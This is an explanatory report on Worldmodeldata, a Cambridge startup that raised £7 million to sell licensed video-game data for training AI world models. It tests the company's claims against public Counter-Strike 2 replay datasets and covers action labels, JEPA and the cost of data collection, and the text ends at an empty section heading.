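# Worldmodeldata's £7 million seed round and the use of video-game data to train AI world models

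## What was announced, and what a world model learns from

Worldmodeldata is a startup in Cambridge, England, that licenses data from video games and packages it for companies that train AI. It hopes to attract customers that are building world models, AI systems that predict how an environment will change, usually given an action taken in it. On 6 July 2026 the company announced a £7 million (about €8 million) seed round, an early sale of shares to outside investors. Iona Star Capital, a London venture capital firm, led the round.

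Worldmodeldata closed the round in December 2025, seven months before announcing it, according to The Next Web's *Cambridge’s Worldmodeldata raises £7M to turn video games into AI training data*. Rhea Loucas, its founder and chief executive, said the pause was deliberate and gave her team time to learn what kinds of data AI labs were looking for. The company had no signed customers at the time of the announcement.

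Tech.eu's *Worldmodeldata lands £7M to turn gaming data into AI training* calls Loucas a serial entrepreneur but names none of her earlier companies. A Rhea Loucas has run PlanetPlay, a not-for-profit that enlists game studios and players in environmental projects. PocketGamer.biz's *PlanetPlay launches advisory board to drive environmental action in video games* quotes her as its chief executive, and The Org's *Rhea Loucas* profile also lists a firm called Sphaira Innovation and almost three years as an auditor at EY. This is probably the same person, since the background fits, but the reports of the funding round do not mention PlanetPlay.

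The chairman, Lord Richard Allan, was a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Commons from 1997 to 2005 and has sat in the House of Lords since 2010. He worked for Facebook from 2009 to 2019, before it was renamed Meta, and finished as a vice president of public policy. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page also lists him as a member of a 2022 Lords committee on digital fraud. His experience is in regulation and policy, which is useful to a company that advertises licensed data as the alternative to scraping the web.

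Iona Star invests in young AI and data companies. Tech.eu's *Iona Star LP announces £22M first close* (2024) reported that in October 2024 it had raised the first £22 million of a fund with a £40 million target, and that it expected to invest between £1 million and £3 million in each company. Most of the £22 million came from the investment company Castelnau Group and the retailer Frasers Group. Castelnau Group's *Iona Star LP announces the successful first close of its Fund* describes their commitments as up to £10 million each over the life of the fund, so the fund did not necessarily have the cash at the start. If Worldmodeldata's money came from this fund, either Iona Star went well above its planned range or other investors supplied more than half of the £7 million. The reports of the round name no other investors. Gerry Buggy, a co-founder of Iona Star, said in 2024 that the firm was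 finding companies with "moats, particularly around proprietary datasets", meaning data that competitors cannot easily copy. A library of licensed game recordings fits that description if the licences keep rivals out.

Worldmodeldata plans to spend the money on product development, hiring and more agreements with data suppliers as it works towards a library of one million hours, according to UKTN's *Worldmodeldata raises £7m to accelerate gaming data for AI training*. The sum is small for this field. General Intuition, which trains its own models on game data, raised another $220 million in September 2026, according to Takahashi's *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (2026).

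### What a world model predicts

Engineers have long had one kind of world model, the physics simulator, in which programmers write down the laws of motion and a simulated robot practises under them. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey of the field, point out that such simulators simplify the physics to keep the computing affordable, and that they do badly with soft objects such as cloth. A learned world model gets its rules from recordings instead. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to what actually happened next. In a simplified form of the survey's notation, the model estimates

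p(next | current, action)

which is the probability of each possible next state or observation, given the current one and the action.

The formula assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that still matters. A single video frame often lacks some of that information. For example, a picture of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, so a model that works from video usually needs several past frames or a running summary of them.

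At each moment, a game produces an observation, a game state and an action. In Counter-Strike 2, the team shooter that Worldmodeldata shows on its website, the observation is the picture on one player's screen. The game state is the set of values that the game engine holds about the match, including each player's position, speed and remaining health. The action is what the player does, such as pressing the key that moves the character forward, and an action label is a record of that key press.

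The engine draws the picture from the game state, but the picture leaves out some of the information in that state. A wall looks the same whether or not an opponent is crouching behind it. A model that receives only the picture and the player's key press therefore can't be sure what will happen in the next second, because an opponent may step out. The game state shows where the opponent is, but the opponent's next move depends on another person's key presses, which are also action labels.

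Researchers use the word "state" more loosely than this. Mei and colleagues use it for camera images, a robot's readings of its own joints, or a compressed summary that the model computes. A model trained on game video has to build that kind of summary, and researchers can check it against the engine's values.

A trained world model can be used for planning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a planner that starts with an observation of the present and an image of the goal. It runs a candidate sequence of actions through the model, measures how far the predicted end point is from the goal, and adjusts the actions to reduce that distance. This lets a robot test many movements without making them, which is useful where real trials are slow or dangerous. The method depends on the model correctly predicting how different actions change the outcome.

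### Predicting pixels or predicting a representation

Many world models generate video, predicting the next moment as a picture. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead predicts a list of numbers called a representation. It converts the current observation and the next one into separate representations, and learns to predict the second from the first. The training error is the distance between the predicted representation and the real one. According to *VJEPA* (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun first proposed JEPA as a basis for world models and planning.

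The aim is efficiency. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), a model that must reproduce every pixel uses part of its capacity on texture and lighting, which may have no bearing on what to do next. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) similarly argues that planning needs accurate predictions of how different actions lead to different futures, but doesn't need photorealism. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA that takes robot actions as input, takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a comparable planner that generates pixels. But the approach introduces a new fault, known as collapse, in which a JEPA drives its training error to zero by giving every scene the same list of numbers. Designers have to build in safeguards against it.

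A model's architecture affects how much labelled data a developer needs. *VJEPA* describes one recipe in which developers first train a JEPA at large scale on internet video, which has no action labels, and then add a lighter stage that teaches it the effects of actions. Mei and colleagues likewise see video models as a route to realistic simulation without prohibitive amounts of action-labelled data. The question matters to Worldmodeldata, which published a position paper on game data in September 2025 that paid particular attention to JEPA. The second stage still requires labelled data, which the company could sell, but it is much less clear whether it requires anything like a million hours.

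### One bit at a junction

To see what an action label adds, suppose a player in a driving game comes to a T-junction. Players turn left there half the time and right the other half, and nothing on the screen beforehand shows which way a player will turn.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a model with video alone, the two futures each have probability ½, and the uncertainty is

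−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

More footage of the same kind does not help. After ten million junctions, the model will have an excellent estimate of the odds, but its predictions will still be wrong half the time. If the input also includes the key press, the uncertainty falls to zero, because the view of the left-hand road has probability 1 given the junction and the left key.

The effect of the missing bit depends on the type of model. If a model outputs a single picture and is trained to minimise squared error in each pixel, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the two futures, a blur of both roads. A model that draws samples can produce a sharp road, but it will be the wrong one half the time.

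In this example, only the player's choice is uncertain, and the road's behavior is fully predictable once that choice is made. A model given only video has to predict the player's choice and the world's response together, with no clean way to separate them. This matters more for planning than for making good-looking video, because planning requires comparing the result of turning left with the result of turning right, and a model without an action input provides no way to specify the turn.

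The junction is close to a best case for labels, though. If nine players in ten turned left, the uncertainty without a label would be only about 0.47 bits, and on a straight road it would be near zero. Once the view has begun to swing left, the next few frames are easy to predict from the video alone. Most of the value of labels therefore comes from moments when play could go more than one way, and an hour of recorded play may contain many such moments or few. In a busier scene, some uncertainty remains even with the player's own label, because another car may pull out.

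Labels also have to line up with the pictures in time. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), which trained a model to play games by imitating people, shows the usual arrangement. Its contributors recorded play at 20 frames per second and stored each frame with the keyboard and mouse input of that moment, so the data alternate between observations and actions. Each frame lasts 50 milliseconds, so if the log of key presses ran 100 milliseconds late, the car at the junction would start to turn two frames before the recorded key press, and the model would learn from effects that precede their causes. Loucas and others in the field call correctly paired data action-conditioned.

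### Where action labels come from

Ordinary web video lacks action labels because a video file stores only pictures and sound. An uploaded gameplay video shows what appeared on the screen but doesn't include the player's key presses. Dashboard camera footage likewise shows the road without the steering angle.

However, some people who post game videos overlay a live display of their controller inputs. *NitroGen* (2026), a project by the chip company NVIDIA, trained a model to read those displays and recover the actions frame by frame. Developers can also record people's inputs as they play. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* collected more than 8,300 hours of play this way, or about 600 million image-action pairs. Robots can log their own commands too, but Mei and colleagues describe expert demonstrations on robots as extremely expensive to collect.

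A game engine already has the labels, because it needs them to run the game. At every tick, or update step of the simulation, the engine takes in the players' inputs and computes the new positions, speeds and health. Drawing the picture comes afterwards. Some games save this data for their own purposes. *Bleeding Edge*, an online team game, stored its matches on the game's servers as replay files, which record game events and states so that software can later render video from them. Each file held a representation of the internal game state and all players' controller actions, according to *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), which used the recordings for research. Players could watch the replays for fun or to improve.

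A camera supplies none of this directly. Software can estimate depth and speed from images, with errors, but it can only guess what is behind a wall. *The data layer for World Models*, Worldmodeldata's website, advertises game state that comes "straight from the engine, not inferred from pixels". That is an advantage for positions and speeds, but the numbers are exact only for the game. Programmers decide how well a car in a game grips the road, and Mei and colleagues attribute part of the gap between simulated and real robots to simplifications of this sort.

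Developers who have video and no access to the engine can estimate the labels with an inverse dynamics model. A world model goes from the current moment and an action to the next moment. An inverse dynamics model takes two moments and infers the action between them:

p(action | current, next).

Developers train it on video that has action labels, then run it on video that has none. At the junction, it would compare the frames before and after the turn, detect that the view had swung left, and output "left key". That recovers the missing bit, and the task is easier than prediction because the outcome is already on the screen. Mei and colleagues also describe latent action models, which start with no labels. These models create their own codes for whatever changed between frames, and they often need a small labelled set at the end to match the codes to real controls.

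This technique is awkward for a seller of recorded labels, because a modest amount of labelled play could in principle turn a very large stock of free video into usable training data. It is weakest on actions that leave no trace on the screen. A player may hold the forward key while pressed against a wall, or press reload with a full magazine, and the frames look the same as if the player had done nothing. The inverse dynamics model will probably output "no action" there, whereas a log from the engine would contain the key press. A world model trained on the inferred labels then loses examples of actions that had no effect, which it needs to learn that walls stop people.

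## What the company says it sells, and what can be checked

Worldmodeldata offers recorded key presses rather than inferred ones, along with the picture and game state at the same moment. It describes this product on a website hosted on the domain of Lovable, an AI website builder, though its sales email address uses a domain in the company's own name. The website's sales pages are good evidence of what the company intends to offer, but much weaker evidence of what it already has.

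### The product

The company divides the product into six layers. The video is 1080p footage of a game from several viewpoints, with a timestamp on each frame that ties it to an engine tick. The telemetry and game state cover the position, speed and orientation of every object at every tick, along with health, inventory, score, camera position and depth (the distance from the camera to whatever is in view). The company counts the alignment of these streams as a separate layer and guarantees that they will stay aligned. The product also includes the players' controller, mouse and keyboard inputs, which the company describes as "recorded, not inferred".

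The other two layers go beyond recording. Custom environments are scenarios the company would build out of commercial games, where a customer's AI agent could act and see the results. Annotations of intention describe what a player was trying to do, which sub-goals they achieved, and which events caused others.

Customers receive the data as Parquet, HDF5 or JSON-L files, which most machine-learning teams can already read. In a plain-text summary of its site, Worldmodeldata names Counter-Strike 2 as its first game. It offers separate contracts for datasets and for an "Agent Sandbox", which presumably means access to the custom environments. Buyers have to ask for a price.

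Researchers with nothing to sell, including Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *EgoCS-400K*, also report a shortage of video with matching actions, so the company has probably identified a real need. However, Guo and colleagues responded by building a dataset from Counter-Strike, the same series the company is starting with.

The figure of more than 200 properties per frame somewhat overstates how much information the data contains. The company shows 20 of them for Counter-Strike 2. Some contain information that the picture may lack, such as whether a line of fire crosses a player's hitbox, the invisible shape the game uses to decide whether a shot lands. Others add very little. The tick rate should be the same in every row, and the code that identifies the map's geometry should stay the same throughout a match. The view matrix, a grid of 16 numbers that the engine uses to draw the scene,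 can mostly be calculated from the player's position and aim, which other columns already record.

The company advertises streams synchronised at 128 ticks per second. When Valve released Counter-Strike 2 in 2023, the game's servers ran at 64 ticks per second and logged the timing of inputs between ticks. If they still do, a 128-tick dataset requires either specially configured servers or software that interpolates every other row. Interpolated rows would be harmless for most training, but they would not be the exact engine output that the company promises.

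According to UKTN, the data comes from titles built on engines such as Unreal and Unity, but Counter-Strike 2 runs on Valve's own engine, Source 2. Tools that extract data from Counter-Strike 2 would therefore not work on the other games without changes. To supply the "hundreds of different titles" it promises, the company would probably need to do new extraction work for each engine and for many of the individual games.

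The annotations of players' intentions are the layer least likely to reach a large scale. A game engine doesn't record what a player meant to do, so someone has to infer it from the play, and the company says that humans annotate the goals and sub-goals. Even if annotating an hour of play took only an hour, a million hours would take 500 person-years, assuming each annotator works 2,000 hours a year. Human annotators could cover a small selection of the library, and software would have to estimate the intentions in the rest.

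Anyone with a corporate email address can try the demonstration, a 60-second browser game called Cat Field, and download the resulting data frame by frame. This shows what the product looks like, but the game was built for the purpose, and the difficult part is extracting the same data from a commercial shooter. A sample from a single Counter-Strike 2 match would be a better test. A buyer could check, over thousands of shots, whether the muzzle flash appears when the log records the fire button being pressed. At 128 ticks per second, each tick lasts about 8 milliseconds, so a delay of even one video frame should be easy to find.

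### The position paper

Worldmodeldata published its position paper, "Game-Generated Data, An Untapped Resource for Advanced AI Training", on 3 September 2025. According to the company's summary, the paper explores how data from games could open up new possibilities for AI training. The company calls JEPA a state-of-the-art architecture for building world models, "with a vision for achieving human-level intelligence".

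The summary mentions no experiment, trained model, or comparison of results with and without game data. That is normal for a position paper, which argues for a view, but a buyer needs to know how much the data improves a model, and the company's site gives no such measurement. The timing also makes a substantial experiment unlikely. The company was formed on 19 August 2025, 15 days before the paper's date, according to CorpSignals' *Worldmodeldata Limited*, which copies data from the UK company register.

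JEPA is also mixed evidence for a company that sells action labels in bulk. According to AWS's *World models and the multimodal AI stack rewriting the rules of robotics*, Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model on more than one million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot video. If other developers train this way, a million-hour library would be useful to them mainly as a replacement for internet video in the first stage. Game data might be better for that stage because it is cleaner and includes exact positions. To show this, someone would have to train the same model on equal amounts of each and compare the results.

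### The 25-times claim

The company says that one million hours would be 25 times the largest existing dataset, a comparison that The Next Web describes as the company's own and unverified. That implies a dataset of 40,000 hours, the same figure that FrenchWeb's *Les jeux vidéo vont-ils entraîner les robots de demain ?* gives for the largest datasets now available. *NitroGen* uses a dataset of this size and describes it as the largest open-source gaming dataset. The company is therefore probably comparing its target with NitroGen's dataset, and the claim is roughly right for openly released game data with action labels. But the comparison is between a target and a dataset that already exists, and "largest existing" covers much more than open game data.

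Worldmodeldata omits the Minecraft dataset that OpenAI assembled for its Video PreTraining (VPT) project. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) puts that dataset at eight years of gameplay, or about 70,000 hours. Including it would reduce the ratio from 25 to about 14. However, OpenAI produced most of the action labels by running an inverse dynamics model over web video, and it released only the much smaller part of the dataset that paid players had recorded. Worldmodeldata could therefore reasonably leave VPT off a list of public datasets of this size.

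Private collections are a bigger omission. Medal, an app for recording and sharing game clips, supplies data to General Intuition. According to Sacra's *General Intuition Data Loop Advantage*, Medal produces billions of clips a year, tied to players' inputs. Sacra gives no average length, but if clips average only ten seconds, one billion of them total about 2.8 million hours. General Intuition keeps this data in-house, so a robotics company can't buy it, but the collection is probably larger than the library Worldmodeldata hopes to build.

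Arkadium, a company that makes casual games, advertises 1.7 billion plays a year and more than 200 billion gameplay images for AI training. At one minute per play, that would be about 28 million hours of play a year. But if the two figures cover the same period, each play has only about 118 images on average, or roughly four seconds of video at 30 frames per second. Total hours of play can therefore greatly overstate how much video a collection contains.

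Meta had already used one million hours of internet video for V-JEPA 2, so that amount is not a record either if video without action labels counts. The Decoder's *China's Orca world model matches specialized robotics systems* reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used 125,000 hours for its Orca model, about three times the size of NitroGen's dataset. Orca's base model used no action labels.

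The company has also described its project as the world's largest database of training data generated by video games, according to Signalbase's *Worldmodeldata Secures $9.4M*. Given Medal's volume, the claim could probably be true only of data for sale.

An hour of NitroGen's data is not equivalent to an hour of Worldmodeldata's. NitroGen covers more than 1,000 games but includes no engine data, while an hour of Counter-Strike 2 from Worldmodeldata should contain much more detail about a single game. A developer who wants a model to cope with unfamiliar environments may prefer NitroGen's range of games, but testing whether a model has learned the positions of hidden objects requires the engine's records.

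### What a million hours would take

Reports of the deadline differ. The Next Web, UKTN and FrenchWeb give the end of 2026. A July 2026 Tech.eu article gives "by the end of next year", which would be the end of 2027. One guess is that someone drafted the announcement in December 2025, when the round closed and "next year" meant 2026. On its website, the company says only that it is "building toward one million".

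The number of matches required depends on how much usable play each match provides. The simplest assumption is ten players for an hour each, or ten player-hours. A model called *CS2 Match-Level Hierarchical World Model (scale300)* provides a rough check. Its developer trained it on 300 matches from a public dataset by the AI company Reka, cut into 6.94 million one-second windows that start half a second apart. Each window therefore adds half a second of new play, which makes

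6.94 million × 0.5 seconds ≈ 964 hours,

or about 3.2 hours per match. The developer may have used only some of the ten views, or the clips may leave out the time after a player's death and the breaks between rounds. If the second explanation is right, ten player-hours per match is about three times too generous.

| Estimate | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily pace for the end of 2026 | No hours in hand on 6 July 2026; 179 days | About 5,600 player-hours |
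| Daily pace for the end of 2027 | No hours in hand on 6 July 2026; 544 days | About 1,800 player-hours |
| Counter-Strike matches | 10 player-hours per match | 100,000 |
| Counter-Strike matches, lower yield | 3.2 player-hours per match | About 310,000 |
| Storage for video | 10 Mbit/s, or 4.5 gigabytes per player-hour | 4.5 petabytes |

Capturing 5,600 hours a day means recording about 233 players at once, around the clock. If the company instead renders its video from replay files, it needs about 233 machines running nonstop at normal playing speed, or fewer if they can render faster.

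This is demanding for a small company, but not absurd. There is plenty of play to record, since a million people playing for one hour produce a million player-hours, and the company writes of "millions of skilled players" in the games it uses. Storage is also affordable. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, close to what large cloud providers charge, 4.5 petabytes would cost $90,000 a month, or about $1.1 million a year, a little over a tenth of the seed round. The game state would add little, because 200 numbers of four bytes each, recorded 128 times a second, come to about 0.4 gigabytes an hour before compression. Some properties consist of several numbers, so the real figure would be higher.

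If the company spent the whole £7 million on a million player-hours of data, it would have £7 for each hour, but the money also has to cover salaries and product development. Paying individuals anything like a normal wage to play would use up the round long before the library reached a million hours. The company therefore needs suppliers that will provide gameplay cheaply in bulk, or in return for a share of later sales.

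It is unclear how much gameplay the company has recorded so far. It advertises "petabytes of synchronized capture and billions of ticks of gameplay", but the passage could describe either its current data or the library it plans to build. At 128 ticks per second, a billion ticks is about 2,200 hours and a million hours is 461 billion ticks, so "billions" suggests a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of hours. But one petabyte of video at 10 Mbit/s is about 220,000 player-hours. The two figures are consistent if the company counts each tick once per match but stores ten views of it, since 220,000 player-hours would then be 22,000 hours of matches, or about 10 billion ticks. They are also consistent if it stores video at a much higher quality. The company could resolve this by stating how many player-hours it has recorded.

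### Ten views of the same match

Counting in player-hours also makes a library look more varied than it is. *OpenCS2*, a public dataset of Counter-Strike 2 video, contains ten synchronized views of each round, one per player. When one player shoots another, both players' views contain the same event. A model trained on nine of these views will usually learn less from the tenth than from a view of a different match.

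Statisticians have a standard formula for samples that come in clusters like this:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of player-hours, m is the number of views per match, and ρ is the correlation between views of the same match, from 0 for unrelated views to 1 for identical ones. With a million player-hours and ten views per match, a ρ of 0.1 gives the equivalent of about 526,000 independent hours, and a ρ of 0.5 gives about 182,000. These values of ρ are illustrative, and the formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a neural network would learn.

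The overlap helps for some purposes. A model trained on several views of one event can learn that they all show the same three-dimensional scene. The other players' recorded inputs also remove some of the uncertainty in a single view. But developers have to put all ten views of a match in the same set when they divide the data for training and testing. Otherwise the test set will include events that the model was trained on from another angle, and its score will be too high.

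Play is also repetitive from one match to the next. In the recordings behind *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models*, players spent much of their time around the points where they enter the map and in the narrow corridors leading to its main area. A random sample was full of these places and missed other parts of the map. Some hard-to-reach spots might appear only once in the collection. The researchers restricted the data to one character and selected recordings that covered the map more evenly. They could then train a dynamics model, which predicts what happens next, on about one day of play.

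That model covered a single environment, so the result does not show that a day of data is enough for a model that has to work across many games. The researchers also needed a large collection to select from, because rare events are hard to find in a small one. This suggests that much of the value of a large library like Worldmodeldata's lies in choosing the right hours from it. The company offers to curate datasets for each customer, who may then want to buy far less than the full million hours.

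### The company's position since July

In July the company had no revenue or signed customers and a team of about ten, including advisers and contractors, according to The Next Web. Loucas presents it as a neutral supplier that will sell to everyone. This should help with AI labs that would rather not buy from a competitor, but it also means the company has no models of its own to show that the data works.

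The register listing on CorpSignals shows five directors, four of whom joined in about November and December 2025, around the time the round closed. It also shows one owner with a stake of at least 75%. If that entry was up to date and the full £7 million bought new shares, the investors hold at most a quarter of the company, which would value it at £28 million or more. This inference is weak because the entry may be older than the round.

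Worldmodeldata's site describes its collection as licensed, but neither the site nor the coverage names a game studio or publisher that has licensed data to the company. GRID, another supplier, gives more detail. It distributes official data from esports matches, lists Counter-Strike 2 among its titles, and says its commercial tier includes the right to train AI. A Worldmodeldata customer would have to ask who granted the rights to Counter-Strike 2 and what those rights cover.

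By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline in most of the reports, the company had apparently not announced any customers, any licensors or the number of hours it had collected. It may have made progress without announcing it, since AI labs often keep their data suppliers confidential. UK law gives a new private company 21 months to file its first accounts, so official figures may not appear until May 2027.

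## Public datasets built from Counter-Strike replays

In 2026 several groups released Counter-Strike datasets that pair first-person video with the players' inputs and positions, which is most of what Worldmodeldata advertises for its first title. Buyers can therefore compare the company's product with free data. The groups made the datasets from replay files, called demos, which game servers record during matches. HLTV, a Counter-Strike news and statistics website, offers demos from professional tournaments to the public.

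A match consists of one or more maps, and the teams play each map as a series of about 20 short rounds. A player who dies sits out the rest of the round, which greatly affects how many hours a match yields.

### From a replay file to a training clip

The developer starts by extracting the useful parts of the replay file. Guo and colleagues, who made the EgoCS-400K dataset, use the program DemoParser2 to read each player's position, speed, view direction, weapon and pressed keys at every tick, along with events such as kills and the start and end of each round. Reka's software also finds when each player spawns and dies. This step is fast. In the example log in Awpy's *Parsing a Counter-Strike 2 Demo*, a similar program takes 4.46 seconds to read the replay of one map from a professional match.

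Rendering is much slower. The developer opens the replay in the game, locks the camera to one player's viewpoint and records the video, then repeats this for the other nine players. If the game runs at normal speed while recording, 10,000 player-hours take about 417 days on one machine. Assuming a cloud machine with a graphics card costs $1 an hour, that comes to $10,000, or about $1 million for a million hours. Reka has published its renderer, so a buyer could do this for matches of its own choosing. Resolution is set during rendering, so the same replays could produce the 1080p video that Worldmodeldata offers, though this would take more computing and storage than the 720p common in public datasets.

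The developer then has to match the frames to the ticks. Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Esports World Model Dataset*, used replays from Counter-Strike 2 and two strategy games, Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Their main Counter-Strike 2 set has 16 frames per second and 64 ticks per second, so each frame covers four ticks. If a round starts at tick t₀, frame k covers

ticks t₀ + 4k to t₀ + 4k + 3.

One round in the dataset starts at tick 128,546, and a player called FalleN kills an opponent 3,571 ticks later, at tick 132,117. At four ticks per frame and 64 ticks per second, the kill falls in frame 892, or 55.8 seconds into the round.

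Frame numbers alone don't reliably line up two players' videos. Ma and colleagues checked Dota 2 recordings and found that two views of the same match could be up to 0.83 seconds apart at the same frame number, because the software rendered each view separately. Matching the views by tick removes this error. Guo and colleagues chose 32 frames per second so that each frame covers exactly two ticks. Reka chose 48, which makes each frame one and a third ticks long, so two in three frames fall between ticks. If Reka uses the nearest tick, the error is only about 5 milliseconds, which would affect few models.

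Guo and colleagues discard clips that show a spectator's view, clips whose length doesn't match the tick count, and rounds with missing or inconsistent player views. They cut the rest into segments of 2 to 6.5 seconds, aiming for 4. An algorithm chooses cuts that don't interrupt a reload or a grenade throw, leaving half a second of video before each action where possible. A vision-language model then writes captions constrained by the recorded actions, though Guo and colleagues warn that these may still contain visual errors. Reka and *OpenCS2* leave each player's round as one clip. All of these datasets pair each video file with a table of data.

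### What one row contains

Ma and colleagues print the row for FalleN 17 ticks, or about a quarter of a second, before that kill:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Tick | 132,100 |
| Position (X, Y, Z) | 322.28, −826.39, −127.97 |
| Velocity (X, Y) | 31.51, 50.26 |
| View direction | Yaw −32.92°, pitch 70.92° |
| Health and armour | 95 and 0 |
| Weapon and ammunition | P2000 pistol, 12 rounds |
| Money | 1,600 |
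| Movement keys held | Left and right |
| Fire, jump, crouch | None |

The pitch means FalleN is looking steeply down at an opponent about five metres below. He is also holding both the left and right keys. These should cancel out, so the video shows little sign of either key press, and an inverse dynamics model would probably miss both. The replay recorded them, so this free dataset already matches what Worldmodeldata promises for keyboard data.

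These datasets have about 20 columns, far fewer than the 200 properties per frame that Worldmodeldata advertises. The replays contain much more than the datasets keep. PureSkill.gg, a coaching service for Counter-Strike players, extracts 55 tables from each match. Its *CSDS Spec* covers every footstep and the surface underfoot, every grenade bounce, and each player's inventory at every tick. A developer who needs one of these fields for an *OpenCS2* clip can get it from the replay, because the dataset's creator has also uploaded the source files.

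Replays don't record depth, but researchers can reconstruct much of it. *WorldCast* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) computes depth images from the game's public 3D map files. Those images leave out the players, so Worldmodeldata's depth layer would be more complete if it came from the running game.

### How the datasets compare

| | EgoCS-400K | RekaCS2-10k | *OpenCS2* | Esports World Model Dataset, Counter-Strike 2 part |
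|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | More than 1,000 | 587 on Reka's page, probably more | 794 maps | 50 maps, with 380 more being added |
| Player-hours | More than 10,000 | More than 10,000 | 2,974 | 138, with about 1,050 more being added |
| Video | 32 fps, resolution not stated | 720p, 48 fps | 720p, 32 fps | 720p, 16 fps |
| Actions | Keys, buttons, change in view angle | Keys, fire and scope buttons, change in view angle | Keys, buttons, mouse movement, weapon switches | Keys, buttons, view angles; raw mouse movement in the extension |
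| Game state | Position, velocity, weapon, ammunition | Position, view direction | Position, velocity, health, armour, weapon | Position, velocity, health, armour, weapon, money |
| Replays | Professional, from HLTV; includes the older CS:GO | Professional, from HLTV | Professional, from HLTV | Professional, plus 20 matchmaking maps |
| Licence | None on the project page | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) | CC BY 4.0; tournament terms cover the replays | CC BY-NC 4.0 for the data; footage excluded |
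| Full download | No link in June 2026 | Yes, 63 TB | Yes, 10.6 TB | Main set only |

EgoCS-400K is the largest of these datasets by its published figures, and also the hardest to get. When Guo and colleagues launched its project page in June 2026, the page linked to the paper, the code and a sample viewer, but not to the full dataset. The figures are at least consistent with each other, since 400,000 videos averaging 90 seconds come to 10,000 hours.

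Reka reports more than 10,000 hours and 600,000 videos in its announcement. In November 2026, however, counters on the same page showed 154 hours, 512 videos and 893 rounds. The counters can't be right, because 512 videos lasting 154 hours would average 18 minutes each, and a round lasts about two minutes. They probably count up from zero in an animation that had not finished.

The full 10,000 hours are very likely online, judging by the size of the upload, which Byrne (2026) gives as 63 terabytes in *CS2 Latent World Model (MIRA-style)*. Spread over 10,000 hours, that is 6.3 gigabytes an hour, or 14 megabits per second, an ordinary rate for compressed 720p video. Over only 154 hours, it would be more than 400 gigabytes an hour. The page's count of 587 matches also looks too low. At ten videos per round, 600,000 videos would mean about 100 rounds per match, or nearly five maps, and most professional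 matches are shorter.

*OpenCS2* is smaller, but its licence allows commercial use of the rendered video and data, subject to the tournament terms on the underlying replays. The upload appears to be complete, since its 165,270 player views with three files each would make 495,810 files, and the server holds 496,612. A company with a one-gigabit connection could download the whole dataset in about a day. Adding up the hours across these datasets may well count some matches more than once, because three of the four draw on HLTV.

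The datasets also help establish how many player-hours a match provides. *OpenCS2* averages 3.7 per map, and the main set of Ma and colleagues averages 2.8, because recording stops two seconds after a player dies. In *OpenCS2*, the combined length of all player views is only 5.6 times the length of the rounds, even though every round starts with ten players. At these rates, a million player-hours would require about 270,000 to 360,000 maps.

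Professional play alone is unlikely to provide a million hours. Ma and colleagues collected 105 maps from all stages of the IEM Cologne Major 2026, one of the biggest tournaments of the year. Based on their averages, those maps contain about 290 player-hours, so a million hours would take more than 3,400 tournaments of that size. Worldmodeldata will need recordings of ordinary players, recordings from many other games, or both.

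### What replays lose

Until recently, mouse movement was the clearest gap. Guo and colleagues and Reka estimate it from the rotation of the camera:

horizontal movement = yaw now − yaw at the previous step

with a correction when the angle passes 180 degrees, and the same subtraction for pitch. The result is in degrees, while a mouse reports counts. According to PureSkill.gg, each count turns the view by 0.022 degrees times the player's sensitivity setting. A turn of 11 degrees is therefore 500 counts for a player with a sensitivity of 1 and 250 counts for a player with a sensitivity of 2.

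Degrees are probably the better unit for training a world model. A one-degree turn changes the picture by the same amount whatever the player's mouse settings, so a model that received raw counts would also have to be given the sensitivity. Raw counts are more useful for training an agent that has to operate a mouse as people do. They also capture movement with no visible effect, such as when a player keeps pulling the mouse down after the view has reached its lower limit.

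But newer Counter-Strike 2 replays contain the raw mouse counts. PureSkill.gg now publishes them for every tick, except in matches whose replays are too old to include them, and Ma and colleagues recover them in the unfinished part of their dataset. Recorded mouse input probably gave Worldmodeldata a real advantage when it published its position paper in September 2025, but that advantage is much smaller now.

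Dataset creators also leave some information out by choice. Reka hides the player's weapon because recoil, reloading and switching weapons cause sudden changes in the picture. Hiding it makes the video easier to predict and does little harm if the aim is to learn how a view changes as someone walks and turns. But the videos show little of what happens when a player fires, and Reka's list of keys has no reload key. Ma and colleagues keep the weapon, radar and health display on screen.

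A rendered replay is also a reconstruction of what the player saw. The player's screen may have had a different resolution, different graphics settings and some network delay. A supplier that records live play could capture the original screen, which would help a developer study how people react to what they see. The cleaner replay footage may be better for a model that only has to learn how the game behaves.

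### 64 ticks or 128

All public Counter-Strike 2 sources with a stated tick rate use 64 ticks per second, including OpenCS2, EgoCS-400K and the recordings that Ma and colleagues took from 2026 tournaments. PureSkill.gg, whose collection includes matches from Valve's matchmaking and from FACEIT, a popular independent service, converts ticks to seconds by dividing by 64. Worldmodeldata's figure of 128 ticks per second would therefore still require interpolated rows or specially configured servers.

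The extra rows would probably add little for current models. Ye and colleagues train on 16 frames per second, so 64 ticks per second already give four rows for each frame, and 128 would give eight. Finer timing is most likely to matter for fast actions such as flicking the mouse before a shot, and PureSkill.gg has a separate table for inputs that arrive between ticks. Whether the video and the log match should matter more to a buyer. Ma and colleagues list measuring the timing between events and images as future work, so a supplier that published a careful test of it would offer something their dataset lacks.

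### Models trained on the data

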